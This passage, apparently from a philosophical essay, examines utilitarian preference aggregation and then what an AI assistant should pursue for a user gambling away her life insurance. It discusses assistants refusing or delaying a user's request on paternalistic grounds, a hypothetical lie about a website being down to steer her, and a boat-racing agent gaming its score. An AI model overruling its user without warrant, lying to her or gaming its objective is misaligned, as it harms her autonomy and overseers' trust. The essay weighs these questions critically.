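In the payoff example, a single maximizer makes everyone better off by keeping them all off the platform. But on real campuses, about 40 percent of the TikTok users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave, and many of them wanted TikTok to stay. A maximizer for the whole campus has to weigh their losses against the others' gains. The usual way to do this is to add up everyone's utility, an approach that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports.

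In a 1979 essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino 1992), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out a common objection to adding up people's utilities. Doing so treats different people like different times in one person's life. When a woman has a tooth filled, she bears the pain and the same woman later gets the benefit. But if a maximizer takes 50 units from her to give 51 other people one unit each, the total rises by 1, yet nobody experiences the total, and she has lost 50. So even if utility measures wellbeing exactly and everybody means well, perfectly maximizing the total doesn't guarantee that any particular person's life will go better.

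Some people don't mean well, and the sum includes their preferences too. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that they dislike even knowing it is there. Suppose that expelling the minority would lower each member's utility by 1,000 units and raise each prejudiced citizen's by 1. If there are more than 1,000 prejudiced citizens for every member of the minority, a maximizer choosing between expelling the minority and doing nothing will expel it.

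Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that such cases are unrealistic. He wrote that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering, and that ordinary moral intuitions are unreliable guides to situations that never arise. Chang answers that nobody's hatred has to be especially intense, because enough people with mild hatred will produce the same total. Racist preferences could also tip a close decision in more ordinary cases, such as those about immigration or segregation.

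A powerful maximizer might find something better than expulsion, such as curing the citizens of their prejudice. That would be welcome, but the minority's safety would then depend on how easily the prejudice could be cured. As Chang points out, we would still oppose the expulsion if the prejudice were incurable.

Sen illustrated the problem with two ways of helping a poor man at a rich man's expense. In one, the government taxes the rich man and gives the money to the poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. If each man's utility is the same in both cases, someone who maximizes total utility has no reason to prefer the tax. Real people also have preferences of this kind. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, including one named Joy of Destruction, that show people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

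### Counting preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore every preference about what other people should get, not just malicious ones. He called these external preferences, and distinguished them from personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. In his example, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for them, which is an external one.

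Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. Suppose there is one dose of medicine for two sick children. An orphan would gain 6 units of utility from it. A boy with a large family would gain 5, and four of his relatives would gain 1 each from his recovery. The total is 9 for the boy and 6 for the orphan, so a maximizer gives the boy the medicine although the orphan needs it more. Dworkin objected that such sums make a person's chances depend on how much affection or respect others have for him.

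Hart replied that leaving external preferences out would be undercounting. Ignoring what the boy's relatives want most doesn't obviously treat them as equals. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

Dworkin's argument concerns political preferences, such as a Nazi's preference that Jews get less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarianism starts from the principle that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so Dworkin thought that a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's preference as wrong and could not consistently help to satisfy it. Chang doesn't see a strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a view is false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But it would be odd for a utilitarian to harm some people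 because a theory he rejects is popular.

Dworkin didn't think external preferences were bad in themselves. In a 1976 exchange in The New York Review of Books, a reader objected that welfare programs depend on them. Dworkin answered that liberals necessarily hold some external preferences, but that a program of social justice has to be justified by its merits, and its popularity can't add to them.

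This seems right for the Nazi and the welfare program, but the sick boy's family is a harder case. If he dies, his relatives will grieve, and their grief is a loss to them on almost any theory of wellbeing. A stranger who favors the boy on principle, but would feel nothing either way, loses much less, if anything. Dworkin's rule excludes both preferences because they are about someone else. A maximizer concerned with wellbeing would have reason to count the grief and ignore the stranger's preference, even though counting the grief makes things worse for the orphan.

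### Maximizing only part of what people want

Harsanyi originally excluded fewer preferences. He kept people's concern for their families and friends but left out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice," even when these would survive full information and careful reasoning. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward other people, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, only the malicious part of a person's personality is excluded from the moral community, and he remains a member. In later work, which Chang cites, Harsanyi accepted Dworkin's broader exclusion.

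Excluding sadism is easy to accept, but excluding envy could bring back the problem of the platform. Suppose a maximizer for the whole town classified the misery of staying off while others are on as envy, and ignored it. It would value staying off at 0 however many people joined. Its total would then be highest with about a sixth of the town on the platform. Those people would be at about 2.5 each, but everyone else would be at about −5, worse off than if the platform had never opened. The misery of being left out may include some envy, but it also comes from losing touch with friends.

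Dworkin's rule can also leave out too much. He would ignore even a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would have a reason to push an ascetic into consuming more and to stop environmentalists from recycling. Chang would count people's moral views about how they themselves should live and exclude only their views about how others should live.

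Even this narrower exclusion can produce a result that everyone likes less than an alternative. Sen showed in 1970 that respecting people's rights over their own lives can conflict with what they all prefer. In his example, a prudish man would prefer that nobody read a certain novel, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbor enjoy it. The neighbor would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to. If a maximizer counts only each man's preferences about his own reading, the neighbor gets the book, although both men would prefer the prude to have it. Chang would let the neighbor give up his right to the book if both men wanted that. But they probably wouldn't be better off if the prude read a novel he disliked and the neighbor went without one he would have enjoyed.

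A defender of strict maximization can reply that anyone who excludes a preference is no longer maximizing people's utility functions. Chang accepts this. In Sen's terminology, Chang's theory is neither utilitarian nor "welfarist," because it depends on where people's utility comes from as well as how much there is. Chang thinks it is still faithful to the ideal of equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive. That may be a better aim than maximizing the full sum, but somebody would have to decide which preferences count, and the maximizer would then need a way to separate them from the rest.

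The students who didn't use TikTok show how hard the second task could be. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 83 percent of them would pay to have the participating users at their university leave, and the average amount was $65. Some presumably felt left out, while others may have thought their classmates were wasting their time. Chang's rule would count the first motive and ignore the second, but a student could offer the same amount for either reason.

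## What an AI system should pursue on a person's behalf

Suppose Mollie has an AI assistant that manages her money. One Friday night, while sitting at a video poker machine, she asks it to cash in her life insurance and send her the proceeds. The policy would support her son if she died. She knows the odds, and she has said she feels "less able to stop." The assistant could do what she asks, refuse, or do something in between, such as asking her again in the morning.

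Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims or values, mostly assume that a system should pursue a person's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values. Of these, 82 percent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87 percent used some form of utility maximization, and 79 percent never defined values. The sample came from papers citing four well-known works on training AI systems with people's preferences, which probably raised the first two figures.

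### Satisfying preferences without being sure of them

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles for machines from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them.

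Being uncertain gives the machine a reason to ask. An early formal version of the idea, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), describes a robot that wants to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know her utility function, so it treats her use of its off switch as evidence. Mollie's assistant could reason in the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that cashing in the policy is worth 20 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −40, while keeping the policy is worth 0. If she would say yes only when the money was worth it to her, then

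cashing it in at once = 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4,

asking her first = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12.

A machine that was certain of her preferences would gain nothing by asking, and would have no reason to let her stop it.

But Mollie might say yes no matter what the money was worth to her. Asking would then be worth −4, the same as cashing in the policy at once, and the assistant would do better to refuse. So a machine that follows Russell's principles may still overrule her if it thinks she is wrong about her own preferences. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so robots can learn what they prefer only with much better models of how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't supply such a model.

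*On Controllability of AI* also objects that nobody can safely control a machine that doesn't know how it should do its job. That seems unfair, since a doctor who knows she is unsure what a patient wants is safer than one who is wrongly sure. A more serious problem is that Russell's machine is uncertain only about what Mollie prefers, not about whether getting it would be good for her. If it became almost certain that, all things considered, she ranks more play above the policy, it would have almost no reason left to hesitate.

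### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow and finds a problem with each of the first five.

| What the assistant follows | What it does about Mollie's policy | Why Gabriel moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Takes the fastest offer, however bad | She may not mean exactly what she says |
| Her expressed intentions | Gets her a fair price | She may intend something harmful or be misinformed |
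| Her revealed preferences | Might cash it in before she asks | People often choose what harms them |
| Her informed preferences | Probably cashes it in, since she knows the odds | Informed people can still have harmful aims |
| Her interests or wellbeing | Probably keeps it | What is good for her may be wrong |
| Values | Depends on whose values they are | |

Gabriel's example of following instructions too literally is a program that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. A system that followed its designers' intentions would have tried to finish the race.

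Revealed preferences would let an assistant act quickly when nobody has time to instruct it, but they are least informative about rare situations, such as emergencies. Mollie has only one life insurance policy, so an assistant could infer little from her past choices about what she would want done with it. Gabriel also cites the problems of external and adaptive preferences.

Gabriel considers requiring people's aims to be worthwhile, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass. But philosophers disagree about which aims qualify, and he thinks there is less disagreement about wellbeing. Most people accept that it includes things like health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. This agreement doesn't settle Mollie's case, because keeping the policy would protect her security, while letting her decide would respect her autonomy.

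He moves from wellbeing to values because an assistant also has to consider other people, and perhaps animals and the environment. It shouldn't steal for Mollie, for example, even if stealing would be in her interest. These are good reasons to limit what an assistant does for its user, but they don't show that it should aim at something other than her wellbeing in decisions that mostly affect her.

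Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can combine a person's wishes with limits on them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Under that principle, the assistant would send Mollie the money unless leaving her son without the insurance counts as harming him. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing moral principles, and doesn't claim to know which ones are right.

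Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that his idea of values is too vague to put into practice. It doesn't help Mollie's assistant on Friday night, because the assistant has nothing to follow until somebody writes a principle for requests like hers.

### The standards of a good assistant

Using the term "preferentist" for the dominant approach, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, divide it into four theses:

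- People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

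They reject all four as general claims. Researchers who use the first thesis usually allow for some error. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If Mollie plays on nine evenings out of ten, the model infers that playing gives her more utility than staying home, by ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. It treats her evenings at home as the errors. It can't represent the possibility that she plays because the machines make it hard to stop, since it assumes that errors are random.

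Against the second thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent can leave some options unranked, and that expected utility theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. Against the third, they argue that people construct their preferences from their values and circumstances, and that these preferences change over time and across settings, so there may be no single set for a system to match. On the fourth, they doubt that any central planner could compute what would best satisfy everyone's combined preferences, or that anyone able to build such a planner would make it impartial.

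They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that developers already do this without describing it that way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves.

A general-purpose AI assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without taking a view on which is best. It recognizes that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It might also refuse to harm other people.

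A good assistant in this sense would remind Mollie what she has said about her son, explain what she would lose, and ask whether she was sure. If she said yes, its standards would conflict, because respecting her values would be a reason to wait, but staying neutral about which choice is best would be a reason to send the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to work out such details. That expectation has some support, because human professions have settled some conflicts of this kind. For example, a bartender can refuse to serve a drunk customer without having a theory of wellbeing.

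*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, objects that if the people negotiating standards have bad values, the process may simply endorse those values. In Mollie's case, casinos would presumably want a say in the standards for her assistant.

### Values, flourishing and honest results

Several of the same researchers have since tried to describe what a system should look for instead of preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ranking mixes a person's values with her impulses, her addictions and the pressure other people put on her. They want AI systems and institutions to use richer descriptions of what people care about. Klingefjord and colleagues offer one such description, defining values as the considerations people use in choosing that are not merely a means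 to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy is a value in this sense.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the idea with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed them about how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion, but turned out to care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Afterward, 89 percent thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but the trial didn't test whether advice based on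 it makes anyone better off.

When a user says she wants to live healthily, Edelman and colleagues would have an assistant find out what she cares about, which might be enjoying physical activity rather than improving her test results. Mollie's assistant would likewise ask what she wanted on Friday night. If she wanted a few hours in which nobody needed anything from her, it might suggest a cheaper way to get them without changing the policy.

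This might work, but it favors values that people are proud to state. Mollie may not cherish the machine zone, so the method might ignore any pleasure or relief she gets from it, which a hedonist would count as a benefit. The questions could also influence her answers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing real help from subtle manipulation is an open problem.

They would also change companies' incentives. An agent acting for thousands of consumers could pay a company according to how much their lives improved. A casino paid this way would have a reason to send Mollie home, but the contract would need a measure of flourishing that the casino couldn't manipulate.

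Laukkonen and colleagues propose "positive alignment," in which AI systems support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare an assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want good judgment and not just obedience, but still make the final decision. Their idea of flourishing combines pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods with the development of virtues and abilities. They would judge an assistant partly by whether its user becomes more capable without it. By that standard, helping Mollie learn to stop would be better than permanently blocking her payments.

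Users could also choose a system that simply follows instructions. If Mollie had asked her assistant on Monday to protect her long-term goals, it would keep the policy on Friday, whereas an obedient one would send the money. But she could switch to the obedient one while sitting at the machine. Somebody would have to decide whether to let her, and combining several theories of wellbeing doesn't help when the theories disagree.

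Kazeev and Phan would judge AI systems by results rather than by the user's approval. For example, they would assess a business plan by whether it produced a viable business. A system should solve the user's actual problem as competently as it can while remaining accurate, honest and lawful.

They make honesty a constraint because a system that pursued only results would learn to lie to people for their own good. Mollie's assistant might falsely tell her that the insurer's website was down until Monday. If honesty were just one consideration among others, a lie that did 5 units of harm and spared her 50 would be worth telling. A constraint rules out the lie however much good it would do. The assistant may still choose what to emphasize and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor does. If it is much more persuasive than a doctor, it could still steer her a good deal through those choices.

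These rules don't determine what should happen to the policy, because the assistant can cash it in lawfully and honestly. Kazeev and Phan use the user's goal to determine which results count, but Mollie wants to keep playing on Friday and wants security for her son when she is at home. They treat choosing between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values, which their constraints don't settle.

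### The case against aiming at wellbeing

Mollie's case makes interference look attractive because most people would agree that she should keep the policy. But an assistant that aims at her wellbeing would have a reason to review everything she asks for. It might refuse to help her buy a motorcycle, leave a well-paid job or join a convent. Interfering with a person's choices for her own good is called paternalism, and it can be objectionable even when it makes her better off. An adult may have a right to make a bad decision about her own life, and her assistant is supposed to work for her.

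Someone would also have to decide what wellbeing is. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?" They think assistants should not harm their users' wellbeing, but they take no position on whether assistants should generally try to improve it. They also warn against assistants that favor the developer at the user's expense. A theory of wellbeing could conceal such favoritism, for instance if a company concluded that people flourish when they spend more time with its products.

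An AI system's mistakes are more serious when it has many users. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. A friend with a mistaken idea of the good life can mislead a few people, but a popular assistant could mislead millions in the same way. Fewer people would then live differently, so it would be harder to learn from their lives that the idea was mistaken.

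Finally, overruling people may itself make them worse off. Gabriel and colleagues cite a psychological theory that people need autonomy, along with competence and close relationships, and suffer without it. Suppose keeping the policy would leave Mollie 10 units better off in other ways, but the humiliation and lost control of being refused by her own assistant would leave her 15 units worse off. Refusing would then leave her 5 units worse off overall. Some people probably are harmed in this way, as the survey answers about mandatory retirement penalties suggest.

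An assistant that aimed at Mollie's wellbeing and understood it would take this harm into account. It would send her the money, or refuse without her noticing, which an honesty constraint would probably forbid. So the harm of being overruled is a reason to pursue wellbeing carefully, but doesn't show that wellbeing is the wrong aim. The objection based on her rights is different, because it applies even when overruling her would leave her better off overall, even counting her humiliation. But her rights limit what the assistant may do, not what it should care about, just as a surgeon can care only about a patient's health and still refuse to operate without consent.

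Even an assistant that defers to Mollie influences the outcome, because it has to decide what to tell her, which options to list first and how quickly to act. It could truthfully say that it would prefer to wait until Saturday afternoon and would send the money then if she still wanted it. Waiting would make her miss one evening's play if she still wanted the money sent, but if she had changed her mind, it would let her keep something that might be hard to replace.

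A short delay seems justified when a decision is hard to reverse and the person has said she doesn't trust herself to make it under those conditions. The delay is still mildly paternalistic unless she has agreed to it, and this reasoning doesn't justify the assistant delaying her motorcycle.

### More opportunities and no ranking

The economist Robert Sugden, who called the hope of reconstructing informed preferences a mirage, would give up trying to rank outcomes for people. He thinks it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she might want, even if her wants are inconsistent. He set out this idea as the "opportunity criterion" in 2004 and developed it in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. Under the criterion, if menu B includes every option on menu A, B gives her at least as much opportunity as A, whichever option she would be better off choosing.

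The criterion avoids the problem of the man who takes whichever dessert is nearest the till, because a cafeteria can offer him both cake and fruit without knowing which he really prefers. Sugden meant it mainly as a standard for markets and economic rules, but an assistant could follow it too. Mollie's assistant would tell her that she could cash in the policy, borrow against it, block her own card or call a counselor, and then do whatever she chose. Nobody would have to define wellbeing or overrule her.

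The criterion handles the social media platform surprisingly well, because it doesn't count the platform's arrival as an improvement, even though the platform seems to give everyone in the town one more option. Once everyone else has joined, a woman can no longer stay off it while her friends are off it too, which was the option worth 0 to her, so her new menu lacks something that was on the old one. The criterion doesn't count the change as a loss either, because it can't compare menus when each contains something the other lacks.

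This standard has more trouble with temptation. Unlimited credit would add nights at the machine to Mollie's options without taking anything away, so by this standard it would be good for her. Sugden argues in defense that a responsible person treats all her choices as her own, including future ones that conflict with what she wants now, and can therefore value being free to act on whatever she comes to want. This argument is reasonable for choices about dessert but much less convincing for Mollie's nights at the machine.

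An assistant could offer Mollie a lock that stops her from cashing in the policy. Some people want such limits, like the participants who used an app to restrict their own social media use. The offer would give her an extra option on Monday, but if she used the lock, she would have one fewer option on Friday. Whether the lock gives her more opportunity depends on which day counts, and the criterion has no rule for choosing one. A lock that opened after a day's notice would be a good compromise, because she could still do everything she could do before, only later.

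But Mollie would have to set the lock herself. Like the woman who would be happier if somebody else threw out her candy, she might find this too humiliating. If she never set it, an assistant following Sugden's criterion would send her the money on Friday night.
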